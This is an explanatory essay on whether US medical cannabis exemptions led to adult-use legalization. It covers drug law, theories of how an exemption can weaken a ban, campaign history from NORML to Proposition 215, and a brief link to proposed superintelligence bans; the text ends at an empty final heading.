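# Medical cannabis exemptions as a route to full legalization, and what they suggest about medical exemptions in an AI ban

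## Medical exemptions in cannabis law and the claim that they led to legalization

A medical exemption permits, for medical purposes, something the law otherwise bans. The best-known examples in the United States concern cannabis. California voters approved the first modern cannabis exemption in 1996. By the end of 2026, 41 states had one, and 24 of those had gone on to legalize adult use, meaning that any adult may possess cannabis, and usually buy it, without a medical reason.

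The wedge claim is that medical exemptions helped cause legalization. Its main rival, the common-cause explanation, is that Americans were growing more tolerant of cannabis anyway and that this led to both kinds of law. In *Options and Issues Regarding Marijuana Legalization*, a 2015 review for the RAND Corporation, Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues noted that some observers credited medical marijuana with raising national support for legalization. The reviewers knew of no direct evidence for this. The closest evidence they could cite was a Colorado study, which found that medical availability had made people see the drug as less risky.

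### Federal and state drug law

People in the United States are subject to both federal and state drug laws. Federal drug law is based on the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into Schedules I to V. Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, which has the tightest controls. According to the Congressional Research Service's *State Marijuana “Legalization” and Federal Drug Law* (2024), Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Doctors cannot prescribe these drugs, and people may lawfully make or handle them only for federally approved research.

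Schedule III is less restrictive. Its drugs have an accepted medical use, and doctors may prescribe them under federal rules on registration, record-keeping and security. But recreational use of a Schedule III drug is still a federal crime, so moving marijuana to Schedule III would not legalize it in the everyday sense.

State drug statutes roughly mirror the federal one, partly because many states adopted versions of the same model act. When a state "legalizes" marijuana, it repeals or narrows only its own ban. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law everywhere in the country, including Denver and Los Angeles.

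Congress cannot order the states to restore their bans. Federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, but the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not conscript state governments to carry out federal policy. In *Printz v. United States*, the Court applied this principle, called the anti-commandeering rule, to a federal law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers. According to the magazine Reason, which draws on the legal scholar Robert Mikos, the rule means that Congress may not compel states to enforce the federal marijuana ban or to copy it. Mikos argues that a state that drops its penalties merely returns to how things stood before any government stepped in, and that Congress has no power to override that.

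So federal agents can still enforce the federal ban, but they may have to do it alone, and there are too few of them. Federal courts nationwide sentenced 3,381 people for marijuana trafficking in the 2016 fiscal year and only 383 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026). Tens of millions of Americans use the drug, and for most of them state law is what matters in practice.

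Federal law has given medical marijuana more protection than recreational marijuana. In every budget since the 2015 fiscal year, Congress has barred the Department of Justice from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Courts have read this as blocking federal prosecution of people who comply with those laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains. The budget clause does not cover recreational marijuana. It also does not change what counts as a federal crime, so if Congress dropped it, prosecutors could in principle pursue conduct from the years when it was in force. Until recently the Controlled Substances Act did not distinguish between medical and recreational marijuana, but in April 2026 a federal order moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III and left recreational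 marijuana in Schedule I.

### Decriminalization, medical exemption and adult-use legalization

People often confuse these three reforms, and the claim that medical exemptions led to legalization makes little sense unless they are distinguished. *Medical Marijuana and Marijuana Legalization* (Pacula and Smart, 2017) defines each reform by what the statute does rather than by how actively local police enforce it.

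Decriminalization means that possessing a small amount for personal use is no longer a crime. Possession may still bring a fine, like a traffic ticket, and selling remains illegal. The definition comes from a 1972 national commission, which said that lowering the penalty is not enough, because a conviction does lasting harm even when the sentence is light. People have used the term loosely ever since. Most lists of the states that decriminalized in the 1970s and 1980s include California and North Carolina, although both only reduced the punishment and kept possession a crime.

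A medical exemption removes state penalties for medical use under stated conditions and leaves the ban in place for everyone else. Adult-use legalization removes criminal penalties and fines for possession, use and supply, typically for people aged 21 and over.

A state can have more than one of these laws. One with a medical exemption may jail nonmedical users, fine them or leave them alone, depending on its other laws. The table groups the 50 states by their most permissive law.

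| Most permissive law in force | A patient who qualifies | Any other adult | States, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-use legalization | May possess and buy | May possess and, nearly everywhere, buy | 24 |
| Medical exemption | May possess and usually buy | Commits an offense, criminal or civil | 17 |
| Low-potency law, or none | May have weak extracts at most | Commits an offense, criminal or civil | 9 |

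The low-potency laws permit only products with little THC, the compound mainly responsible for the high. They are a kind of medical exemption, but most counts list them separately because they are so narrow.

### How a medical exemption works

A patient usually needs a qualifying condition, then a doctor's recommendation, a card and a source of supply. States differ in how strict they make each requirement. This matters a good deal for the wedge claim, since a loose exemption can come close to legalization in practice.

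Most states list the illnesses and symptoms that make a person eligible, known as qualifying conditions. Cancer, HIV, seizures and multiple sclerosis appear on many lists, and so does severe or chronic pain, which is far more common than the others and much harder for a doctor to verify. Some states add an open-ended clause that admits other conditions. The wording varies widely, according to a state-by-state table from the Marijuana Policy Project, a group that campaigns for legalization. Florida admits conditions "of the same kind or class as or comparable to" the listed ones. California accepts any ailment. Delaware accepts any diagnosed condition that a practitioner thinks cannabis would relieve, and lets patients aged 65 and over certify themselves.

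The recommendation is a doctor's statement that the patient may benefit from cannabis. Unlike a prescription, it generally does not commit the doctor to a product, a dose or a number of refills. The states set up this channel outside the ordinary pharmacy system because a doctor could not lawfully prescribe a Schedule I drug, and the Food and Drug Administration has never approved marijuana itself as a treatment for any condition.

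The patient then takes the recommendation to a state agency, which issues a card. The card protects the holder from arrest and lets them buy from cannabis shops. It is optional in a few states, including California and Maine. *The U.S. Now Has Almost 4 Million Registered Medical Marijuana Patients* (Angell, 2026) reports nearly 4 million people on state registers and at least 35,000 clinicians approved to recommend the drug. The true number of patients is presumably higher, because people who skip an optional card are not registered.

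The early laws were weakest on supply. Several protected patients from punishment without making clear where anyone could lawfully get the drug. Later laws license growers and dispensaries, the shops that sell to people with a recommendation or a card, and some let patients grow a few plants at home. Arizona permits one dispensary for every ten pharmacies. Alaska has never had medical dispensaries and relied on home growing until it opened shops for all adults. Alabama's law is among the stricter ones. Doctors must take a course and register before they can certify anyone, patients may not smoke or vaporize the drug, and nobody may grow it at home. Litigation delayed the opening of medical cannabis businesses there for years after the law passed in 2021.

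Caulkins and colleagues described the same range a decade ago. They wrote that the medical system worked as an adjunct to health care in some states, while California and Colorado, at the other end, had storefronts and very broad definitions of who qualified. The phrase "states with medical marijuana" covers all of these systems, which is one reason studies on the subject so often disagree.

### From 1937 to the end of 2026

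Marijuana became a popular recreational drug in the United States early in the twentieth century, and the federal government first restricted it in 1937, using its power to tax (Sacco, 2022, *The Evolution of Marijuana as a Controlled Substance*). In 1970, the Controlled Substances Act replaced the tax approach with a system of schedules and put marijuana in the strictest one.

The first wave of reform came soon afterwards. Twelve states removed or sharply cut their penalties for possession during the 1970s, and many observers thought national legalization was only a matter of time. But South Dakota reversed its decriminalization, and no other state decriminalized possession for 20 years after 1978. Caulkins and colleagues connect the halt with a movement of alarmed parents, at a time when about one in ten high-school seniors reported using marijuana daily. This episode is evidence against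 the view that partially loosening a drug ban leads to further loosening on its own.

Some states also passed medical laws in those years, but the programs depended on federal cooperation and gave patients no legitimate source of supply, so they had little practical effect. In 1996 California voters passed a measure that protected patients whether or not the federal government cooperated. Voters in other states passed similar laws, and in 2000 Hawaii's legislature became the first to do so. In November 2012 voters in Colorado and Washington approved adult-use legalization, making those states the first places in the world to regulate marijuana as a legal product.

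Twenty-two more states followed within eleven years. *These States Are The Most Likely To Legalize Marijuana In 2027* (Angell, 2026) reports that no state has legalized since 2023. After the November 2026 elections, marijuana was still legal in 24 states plus Washington, D.C., according to *Where is marijuana legal?* (Castro, 2026). Massachusetts voters had just declined to repeal their law, and Pennsylvania, where Democrats won control of both chambers, may become the twenty-fifth state. Possession can become legal years before sales do. Virginia has permitted possession since 2021, but sales will begin only in July 2027.

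The medical total is less firm, because it depends on how generous a law must be to count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026) listed 40 states in March, with eight more in the low-potency group and only Idaho and Kansas in neither. In May, Georgia dropped its 5 percent limit on THC and widened its list of conditions, and *Georgia becomes the 41st comprehensive medical cannabis state* (2026), from the advocacy group Marijuana Policy Project, raised the group's count to 41. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (2026), also from May, lists 39. The best figure for the end of the year seems to be 41, give or take a state or two.

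The Marijuana Policy Project counts 31 states that have decriminalized or legalized possession, including seven that have decriminalized it without legalizing it. In the other 19, simple possession can still lead to jail.

### Four questions inside the wedge claim

The claim that medical marijuana led to legalization contains at least three assertions, and applying it elsewhere requires a fourth.

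1. Did campaigners intend the exemption as a first step?
2. Did the exemption widen in use?
3. Did it make legalization likelier or earlier?
4. Would the same happen under a different ban?

Campaigners may have intended medical exemptions to lead to full legalization without the exemptions having that effect, or they may have wanted only to help the sick and contributed to legalization anyway. Their letters, budgets and speeches are good evidence of what they hoped for but poor evidence of what their laws caused.

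Whether a medical exemption widened depends on who actually used it and for what. Pacula and Smart note that people often regard medical programs as thinly veiled recreational legalization. Suppose that is right, and that in some state almost anyone who wanted cannabis could get a card. This might have brought full legalization closer by making open sale look normal. It might also have delayed it, because people who can already buy the drug have less reason to campaign for a new law. Under this second, safety-valve explanation, an exemption prolongs a ban by removing its most unpopular effects. Proof that an exemption widened therefore does not show whether it hastened or delayed full legalization.

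Whether the exemptions made legalization likelier or earlier is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because it depends on what would have happened without them. Every state that has legalized adult use exempted medical use first, but the more popular measure tends to pass first whether or not it helps the other. The Marijuana Policy Project puts public support for medical cannabis at nearly 90 percent, against a solid majority for adult use. The 17 states that have stopped at a medical exemption show that adult-use legalization does not follow automatically, though some of them may yet legalize it. An exemption could also make legalization earlier without making it likelier. If it brought legalization forward by five years in a state that would have legalized anyway, its effect was real but much smaller than the wedge claim usually suggests.

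Even if medical exemptions clearly led to cannabis legalization, they might not have the same effect on other bans. Cannabis is a plant that people can grow at home, about 64 million Americans used it in 2024, and each state could lift its own ban while the federal ban stood. Some proposed bans on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, also provide for medical exemptions. If medical exemptions tend to undo bans, the people drafting these proposals have reason to write the exemptions narrowly or leave them out.

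## Theories of how an exemption could weaken a ban

People who warn that one reform will lead to another are making a slippery slope argument. Critics often dismiss these arguments because a legislature can take the first step and decline the second. Volokh (2003), a legal scholar, replies in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that different people may decide on the second step. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which one decision materially raises the chance that others will later make another. This can happen even when the two decisions are easy to tell apart, because a small group of swing voters who ignore the difference can be enough to bring about the second. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, add that accepting one argument makes the next one more likely to be accepted, but not certain. So the states that have stopped at a medical exemption do not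 by themselves refute the claim that such exemptions make full legalization more likely.

An exemption should rarely lead to full legalization if voters have settled views and like a policy less the further it is from their favorite. Suppose 30 percent of voters want a full ban on cannabis, 40 percent want medical use only and 30 percent want adult use. The middle group can vote with the reformers to pass a medical exemption, then with the prohibitionists to block adult use. For the exemption to lead to adult use, it must make that step easier, change some people's minds or shift political influence, or some voters must like medical use only the least of the three policies.

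### Lower costs

Volokh gives the example of a city considering video cameras on its street lamps. In principle, 60 percent of voters would like cameras with face recognition, 20 percent would like cameras without it, and 20 percent want none. But 30 percent of the people who favor cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system therefore gets 42 percent of the vote and fails, while plain cameras get 56 percent and pass. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so it passes with 60 percent even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

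A medical program could do the same for legalization. The state sets up a licensing office, writes rules for growers and shops, and learns to test products. Some voters may have had no objection to adult use but expected the state to regulate it badly. Seeing a medical program run well removes that worry, though a badly run program should make it worse. The usual sequence of laws fits this account. According to *Influence of Socio-Ecological and Economic Correlates on Marijuana Legalization Policy* (2025), states typically begin with a ballot measure for medical use, add regulations influenced by court decisions, and later pass an adult-use law with licensing and product testing.

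Alaska fits the theory poorly because it was among the first four states to legalize adult use but had no medical dispensaries to build on. It could follow Colorado's example, though, and once one state has a working market, every other state can copy it, with or without an exemption of its own. Lower costs therefore explain the first few legalizations better than the later ones.

### Changed attitudes

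Most people have no expert knowledge of drugs, and Volokh argues that they reasonably treat the law as evidence of how dangerous a drug is. A busy person might reason that peyote is probably dangerous because Congress banned it, presumably after consulting experts. By the same reasoning, a drug that the state lets doctors recommend is probably not so bad. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when interviewers told people that Congress had already enacted them. The effect should be largest when people lack firm views, the subject seems complicated, and the public trusts the lawmakers.

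An exemption helps legalization in this way only if voters notice it, take it as evidence about the drug, and draw a lesson broad enough to cover healthy adults. Each of these steps can fail. Pacula and Smart report evidence that citizens know rather little about their own state's marijuana penalties and policies. People are more likely to notice a dispensary than a statute, so the theory is more plausible for states with many dispensaries. Voters might also conclude only that sick people deserve relief, which is no reason to let anyone else buy the drug. Volokh answers that people forget a rule's limits sooner than its general idea, especially when exceptions accumulate.

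An exemption may also make legalization look less extreme. In a shopping experiment that Volokh describes, half the subjects thought a mid-level camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive third model, people preferred the mid-level camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. While a full ban is in force, the options are to keep the ban, allow medical use or allow adult use, and adult use is the most radical of the three. Once medical use is the status quo and a full ban is no longer under debate, regulated adult use may look like a compromise between the present law and an even looser one.

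What happens after an exemption can also persuade voters to support full legalization, even if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Pacula and Smart describe research on earlier cannabis reforms as mixed and largely statistically insignificant. Many people concluded from it that those reforms had been harmless and that legalization would be too. Pacula and Smart warn against this inference, because a legal commercial market may change prices, potency and products in ways that earlier reforms did not.

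If exemptions change attitudes, opinion should move further in states that have them than in similar states that do not. Even this test is imperfect, because television and newspapers cross state lines. If a report about a sick child in Colorado changes minds in Texas as much as in Colorado, comparing the two states would miss the effect.

Volokh describes a separate process in which people ignore small changes. Voters with limited time may not bother to oppose one more qualifying condition or a slightly higher possession limit, and these changes can add up. This is a good account of how an exemption might widen, but a poor one of the final step to full legalization, because an adult-use ballot measure is a large and conspicuous change.

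### Harder enforcement and unequal treatment

A full ban is fairly simple to enforce because anyone with cannabis is breaking the law. Under a medical exemption, police have to tell patients from other users, and somebody has to judge whether a patient's pain is genuine. The first seven state laws, passed by ballot between 1996 and 2000, made this especially hard because, as Pacula and Smart note, they rarely required patients to register with the state. If officials tire of making such judgments, or think them arbitrary, they may come to prefer a simpler rule.

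Some voters may also object to the unequal treatment. They would accept a ban on everyone, or no ban, but dislike a system in which one person buys cannabis at a shop and a neighbor without a card pays a fine. Volokh sees this kind of reasoning in Dutch court decisions on assisted suicide. The courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then reasoned that the source of the suffering did not matter, and extended the principle to unbearable suffering without terminal illness, later to mental suffering, and in 1994 to a woman of fifty whose pain came partly from the death of her two sons.

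But disorder can just as well lead to a stricter law, as it does in Volokh's own marijuana example. In his hypothetical, the drug is legal and any change needs 55 percent of the vote. A harsh ban would get 50 percent and fail, but a mild one gets 60 percent and passes. People then flout the mild ban. A fifth of the voters never wanted to restrict marijuana but dislike contempt for the law even more, so they now back harsh enforcement, which also passes with 60 percent. Similarly, voters annoyed by sham patients might demand stricter doctors and a shorter list of qualifying conditions. This theory supports the wedge claim only if states with badly policed exemptions gave up the ban more often than they tightened the exemption.

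### Political power and policy feedback

A law can also change which groups have influence. In a hypothetical example from Volokh, half the public owns guns, and 80 percent of owners and 25 percent of everyone else oppose a handgun ban. The ban fails because 52.5 percent of the public opposes it. If costly training rules gradually cut the share of owners to 40 percent, opposition falls to 47 percent and the ban can pass, even though opinion within each group has not changed.

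Medical exemptions could weaken a ban by enlarging the group that benefits from legal cannabis. They also let some members of that group speak openly. Volokh points out that even a mildly enforced ban weakens users politically, because they fear arrest or embarrassment. The astronomer Carl Sagan, for example, wrote in favor of legalization under a pseudonym. A registered patient can tell neighbors about using cannabis without admitting to an offense under state law.

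Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the broader process in which a law creates beneficiaries, firms and officials who defend it and try to extend it. With a medical exemption, these are the patients, the growers and dispensaries, and the agency staff who license them. Nine years before the first state legalized adult use, Volokh imagined a law that allowed marijuana sales but not advertising. He argued that the resulting multi-billion-dollar industry would probably lobby to end the advertising ban, and that it would have money, employees and sympathetic legislators from the states where the crop grew.

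Feedback leads to legalization only if the exemption creates an organized group, the group expects to gain from legal adult use, and it has enough influence to affect policy. The second condition is the doubtful one, because a dispensary with a scarce license has a protected market that legalization might open to larger rivals. *Bootleggers, Baptists, bureaucrats, and bongs* (Rauch and Wallach, 2016) lists commercial and gray-market interests in medical marijuana among the groups that opposed legalization for many years, alongside moralists, public-health advocates and law enforcement. Volokh cites the political scientist John Mark Hansen's finding that people mobilize more readily against threats than for new benefits. Feedback is thus a strong reason to expect exemptions to survive and a weaker reason to expect them to lead to full legalization. Campaign finance records can test this fairly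 directly by showing which side medical cannabis firms funded.

A victory can help a movement even before any industry exists. Politicians do not know exactly how strong a movement is, so they judge it by its record. Volokh calls this effect political momentum. New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923, only four years after the country ratified Prohibition, and one historian thought the repeal gave Prohibition's opponents a great psychological lift. A win for medical marijuana might likewise persuade donors and legislators that wider reform is possible. If so, the effect should be strongest soon after the win, which makes momentum a weaker explanation for legalization twenty years later.

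### Kilmer and MacCoun's account

In 2017 the drug policy researcher Beau Kilmer and the psychologist Robert MacCoun applied reasoning of this kind to cannabis, in *How Medical Marijuana Smoothed the Transition to Marijuana Legalization in the United States*. They argue that medical marijuana helped in five ways:

- It showed that ballot initiatives could change the laws on supply.
- It brought about psychological changes that unsettled the war on drugs.
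- It produced evidence that reformers could use to play down fears about nonmedical sales.
- It created a visible and active industry.
- It revealed that the federal government would let states and cities collect tax revenue from marijuana.

Most of these theories are versions of momentum, changed attitudes and policy feedback. The last theory is more specific to the United States. A state considering legalization had to guess whether federal agents would shut its shops, and medical programs let it find out at lower risk. The early results were discouraging. New Mexico provided for state-licensed dispensaries in 2007, but according to Pacula and Smart, threats of federal prosecution delayed the licenses indefinitely. The theory works only if federal tolerance of medical sales became clear before states legalized fully.

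"Smoothed" is a fairly modest claim, since an exemption could ease a transition that was coming anyway, and explaining how it helped does not show how much. In the 2015 RAND review, Kilmer, MacCoun and their coauthors also knew of no direct evidence for an effect on national opinion. Kilmer and MacCoun's account is better read as a set of plausible channels than as proof that legalization depended on them. Several of the channels are also national. If people in every state learned something from California's experience about ballot campaigns or federal enforcement, comparing states with and without exemptions will understate the effect.

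### The common-cause explanation

A skeptic can explain the whole sequence without any of this. Suppose support for adult use rises by 1.5 points a year everywhere, and support for medical use is always 25 points higher. Medical use will then reach a majority about 17 years before adult use does. Every state that legalizes will have exempted medical use first, even though the exemption contributed nothing. (The numbers are invented, but the gap between California's medical law of 1996 and the first adult-use laws was 16 years.)

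Kleiman (2019), in *The Public-Health Case for Legalizing Marijuana*, puts support for legalization at 12 percent in 1969 and well over 60 percent half a century later, with a slim majority of Republicans in favor by 2017. Medical marijuana was not the only reason for this rise. Hudak and Stenglein (2020) recall that many people expected support to grow, though it was not guaranteed to, as younger generations, who favored legalization most, replaced older ones. Pacula and Smart list other pressures for reform, including the cost of arresting and jailing nonviolent offenders and the search for new tax revenue. They also note that the first four states to legalize had all decriminalized possession before they exempted medical use. These states were already unusually tolerant of marijuana, so they could be expected to adopt each reform first.

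Tolerant voters may want both a loose exemption and early legalization, so states with loose exemptions could legalize sooner even if the exemptions had no effect. To separate this explanation from the wedge claim, a study would have to compare states that were equally tolerant before they adopted exemptions.

The national trend is not decisive either. Kleiman dates the steep part of the rise from about 2000, shortly after the first medical laws, as one would expect if the laws had changed people's opinions. The common-cause explanation also depends on why tolerance rose. If news about medical marijuana was part of the reason, the supposed common cause was partly an effect of the exemptions. Volokh wanted to include case studies of real slippery slopes but left them out because it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

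### The safety-valve explanation

Defenders of a ban may have good reason to allow an exemption. The most damaging opponents of a cannabis ban are cancer patients and parents of children with seizures, whom the police could arrest for seeking relief. Exempting them deprives the campaign for wider reform of its most sympathetic spokespeople. Volokh acknowledges that blocking a modest change can enrage the public and make a larger one more likely, which is why people who oppose the larger change sometimes accept a compromise.

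Winning can also weaken a movement. Donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply after Prohibition took effect, partly because many supporters thought they had already won. Volokh also cites a report that National Rifle Association membership dropped after its candidates did well in the 1994 election, because members no longer felt threatened, though higher dues contributed. Cannabis users with a medical card may similarly lose interest in full legalization, especially if the exemption is loose enough to satisfy many recreational users as well as the sick.

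Evidence that states with exemptions legalized sooner than equally tolerant states without them would count against this explanation. But every state that has legalized adult use had an exemption first, so there are no states that legalized without one to use as a comparison. An exemption may also calm the public for some years while the industry it created grows strong enough to campaign for more. In that case, a study with a short follow-up could find that exemptions delay legalization, while a longer one would find that they speed it up.

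The table gives each theory's predictions on the assumption that nothing else is at work.

| Theory | Timing of legalization | Public opinion | Narrow or loose exemptions | States without an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | After a medical market is running well | Fewer practical worries, same principles | Licensed supply matters more than the list of conditions | Later at first, then able to copy others |
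| Changed attitudes | Gradually, as people get used to medical use | Cannabis comes to seem safer and more normal | Loose ones with visible shops do more | Smaller change, unless news spreads the effect |
| Harder enforcement | After disputes over who is a patient | Impatience with unequal treatment | Loose ones are unstable, narrow ones stable | Ban stays easier to enforce |
| Power and feedback | Once patients and firms are organized | Little change needed | Loose commercial ones do more, if firms want adult use | Later, with no local industry to campaign |
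| Momentum | Soon after a medical victory | Reform seems more winnable | Any clear victory helps | Some help from victories elsewhere |
| Common cause | When support for adult use is high enough | Rises regardless of the exemption | Loose ones come first only because those states are more tolerant | As soon as equally tolerant states with one |
| Safety valve | Later than it would otherwise have been | Less demand for further reform | Loose ones delay it longer | Sooner than equally tolerant states with one |

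## Campaign documents as evidence of intent

Opponents of medical marijuana have long argued that its backers wanted full legalization and used sick people as cover. They often cite a remark by Keith Stroup, the lawyer who founded the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) in 1970.

### Stroup's "red herring"

In 1979 Stroup told *The Emory Wheel*, a student newspaper in Atlanta, that NORML was trying to get marijuana reclassified for medical use. He expected to succeed for chemotherapy patients in at least 20 states that year, and said NORML would be "using the issue as a red herring to give marijuana a good name." This wording is as quoted in HuffPost by Kevin Sabet, a leading opponent of legalization. The remark usually circulates through opponents like him, without the rest of the interview, so it is hard to tell whether Stroup was describing a plan or boasting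 to a student reporter.

The details do fit the period. New Mexico passed the first law of this kind in February 1978, and NORML set up a project to win more of them. Anderson's *High in America*, a largely sympathetic history of NORML, reports that twenty other states followed within two years. Anderson describes the issue's appeal much as Stroup did. He writes that medical use was a humanitarian cause but "also a wonderful political issue," because it put a friendly face on marijuana and attracted old and ill people to the movement.

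Stroup returned to the subject in 2001, in a letter to Steve Kubby, a medical marijuana advocate in California. The legal historian Grossman (2019), in *Life, Liberty, [and the Pursuit of Happiness]*, quotes from a copy that an anti-drug group posted on a web page named after the red herring. Stroup wrote that the debate over medical use "might make it more difficult for us to focus public attention" on legalizing marijuana for everyone. The letter is the nearest thing to a reply, but it is not a denial, since he could have believed both that medical use improved the drug's image and that it distracted people from the reform he cared about most.

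Stroup has been open about using doctors' authority. In *A Founder Looks at 50*, he recalls bringing two Harvard-trained physicians to a press conference during a federal commission's hearings because reporters would not have taken a lawyer's word on health. But those doctors were there to dispute claims that marijuana was harmful, not to promote it as a medicine. At most, the 1979 remark shows that NORML's founder saw publicity value in medical use. Other people wrote and financed California's 1996 law.

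### The patients

One of them started the movement by accident. Robert Randall had severe glaucoma, which destroys sight by raising the pressure inside the eye, and his doctor expected him to go blind within a few years. In 1973, when he was 25, he smoked a joint and noticed that the halos he usually saw around lights had gone. In 1975 police found four marijuana plants at his home in Washington, D.C. Randall went to NORML, where Stroup gave him some research and later some money, but little encouragement. Stroup assumed that if anything settled the matter, it would be NORML's own lawsuit.

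At his 1976 trial, Randall pleaded necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Grossman explains that courts almost never accepted it. But the judge acquitted Randall because other drugs had stopped working, surgery might have blinded him immediately, and his growing and using marijuana did little harm by comparison. Federal agencies also began to supply him with marijuana, which led to a small program for other patients.

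Officials wanted Randall to keep quiet about the arrangement, but he gave interviews anyway. He later wrote that he "deeply resented being the only American with medical access to marijuana." At a NORML conference in December 1977 he met Lynn Pierson, a 26-year-old cancer patient who used marijuana to get through chemotherapy. Pierson helped win the New Mexico law, which passed less than three months later.

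In 1980 Randall and his partner, Alice O'Leary, founded the Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics, which helped patients apply for marijuana from the federal government. Randall also helped draft a bill to move the drug to a less restrictive schedule. Four Republicans, including Newt Gingrich, introduced it in Congress, and it gained more than 70 cosponsors, among them a prominent member of the religious right. Gingrich withdrew his support in 1983. He told Randall that the factual case for medical marijuana was sustainable but the cultural case was not.

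The early patient movement relied on legalizers. According to Anderson, the Alliance began with $5,000 from the Playboy Foundation after several other foundations had refused. O'Leary ran NORML's medical project, and her website lists talks at NORML conferences from 1978 to 1981 and at a legalization conference in Amsterdam. These ties explain why opponents had trouble telling the two movements apart, though they don't make Randall's glaucoma a pretext.

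In San Francisco they were even harder to separate. Dennis Peron had sold marijuana and campaigned for its legalization since the 1970s. Then AIDS spread through the city's gay community, and patients found that smoking marijuana eased their nausea and pain and restored their appetite. Police raided Peron's house in January 1990 and charged him with intent to sell. His partner, Jonathan West, who was dying of AIDS, testified that the marijuana belonged to him, not Peron, and the judge dismissed the case. West died the following week. In 1991 Peron led a campaign for a local measure endorsing medical marijuana, and 80 percent of the city's voters approved it.

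Peron worked closely with Mary Jane Rathbun, a former waitress known as Brownie Mary. She had sold cannabis brownies in the 1970s and began giving them away in the 1980s as her customers fell ill. In 1993 the two opened the San Francisco Cannabis Buyers Club, which soon had at least 8,000 members. In theory every customer needed photo identification and a doctor's note, though the illness did not have to be serious.

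A later group, Americans for Safe Access, grew out of patients' anger at federal raids. Steph Sherer founded it in Oakland in 2002. Sherer had started using cannabis a year earlier for pain from a neck injury that a US marshal caused at a protest. Sherer modeled the group partly on the AIDS movement and presented it as a campaign for patients' rights. Grossman found that by 2007 the media mentioned it more often than NORML.

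### Money and advertising in 1996

California's legislature passed medical marijuana bills in 1994 and 1995, but the governor vetoed both. Peron then took the issue directly to the voters with Proposition 215, which he and his collaborators spent eight months drafting. He needed 433,000 valid signatures, and his volunteers were falling well short until the financier George Soros contributed $350,000.

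Soros hired Bill Zimmerman, a public relations strategist, rather than give the money to Peron. Zimmerman set up a separate organization, Californians for Medical Rights. Other business leaders made large donations to it, including Peter Lewis of the insurer Progressive, John Sperling of the University of Phoenix and George Zimmer of the clothing chain Men's Wearhouse. Zimmerman paid a company to collect the remaining signatures, then ran television advertisements that featured medical professionals and older women. He relied on focus groups and kept people of color and anyone who looked like a hippie out of the campaign's materials. The exclusions annoyed Peron, who had already cut his hair and begun wearing a tie.

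Both men knew from polls that large majorities of Californians favored medical marijuana but fewer than a quarter supported legalizing recreational use. In the official argument that the state mailed to every voter, Zimmerman's team therefore promised in capital letters that marijuana would "still be illegal for non-medical use." This was true of the measure, but it is weak evidence of what the campaigners hoped would happen later, because given those polls they would have made the same promise whatever they wanted.

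A message to allies is more revealing. A week before the election, Kevin Zeese, head of the reform group Common Sense for Drug Policy, emailed other reformers and asked them to respond to the likely victory with "extreme restraint." Even if they saw the measure as a step toward full legalization, he wrote, "it is a mistake to say so publicly." Zeese evidently expected some of them to see it that way, but his stated concern was that careless talk would jeopardize further progress on medical marijuana.

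Peron was less restrained. When the polls closed, he lit a joint for the news cameras, and newspapers across the country printed the photographs. Two weeks later *The New York Times* quoted him as saying, "I believe all marijuana use is medical—except for kids." He reasoned that relieving stress is a medical purpose, so all adult use is medical. Zimmerman, who ran the better-funded half of the campaign, told *The Washington Post* that the real danger to the new law was "crazies from our own side" who saw it "as a wedge to legalizing recreational use of marijuana." By his account, then, some people inside the campaign believed the wedge claim.

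The day after the vote, Zimmerman renamed his organization Americans for Medical Rights and promised to take the issue nationwide. In 1998 voters in Alaska, Arizona, Nevada, Oregon and Washington approved medical cannabis measures, which were generally more restrictive than California's. The restrictions don't show whether the campaigners wanted only to help patients, because people who wanted full legalization, had read the polls and were willing to wait would have included them too.

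### Quarrels between patients and legalizers

Randall had broken with NORML before Proposition 215 reached the ballot. He thought drug reform groups were exploiting patients, while NORML thought he was shunning it to make medical use look respectable. In November 1994 he refused to join a national day of protest that NORML and its allies had planned, partly because he did not want sick people used as props. His Alliance also declined to endorse Peron's club. Randall suspected that Peron really wanted to run "a retail pot shop."

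NORML had supported medical use since 1972 while openly seeking legalization for everyone, but its leaders thought Peron's slogan that all use is medical was dishonest. The slogan also didn't account for people who smoked simply because they enjoyed it.

Dispensary operators disagreed about who should be allowed to buy. Scott Imler, a Methodist minister, had worked on the initiative with Peron before moving to Zimmerman's side. His dispensary in West Hollywood checked customers' paperwork, banned smoking on the premises and served only people with certain serious illnesses. Peron reopened his club in 1997 and sold to anyone with a doctor's recommendation. Imler accused him of running a clown show, and Peron began calling him "Benedict" Imler. *The End of the Red Queen's Race* (Stern and DiFonzo, 2009) reports that years later Imler was still complaining that much of the California trade consisted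 of "pot dealers in storefronts."

The quarrels continued once adult use was on the ballot. Peron opposed later measures to legalize it in California. His opposition is consistent with his slogan that all use is medical, which leaves no recreational use to legalize. It would be odd if he had designed the exemption as a first step toward full legalization.

In Washington State, patient groups fought the 2012 initiative that legalized adult use, partly because they feared that its limit on THC in drivers' blood would catch regular patients. Some committed legalizers opposed it too. Two supporters of a rival group, Sensible Washington, told Culture Magazine that they objected to NORML's endorsement. One of them, Jeffrey Steinborn, said NORML had agreed to publish its concerns about the law along with the endorsement but never did. He blamed "reform fatigue," in which activists have worked for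 so long that they support the first measure that seems to bring them closer to their goal.

### Was the medical case a pretext?

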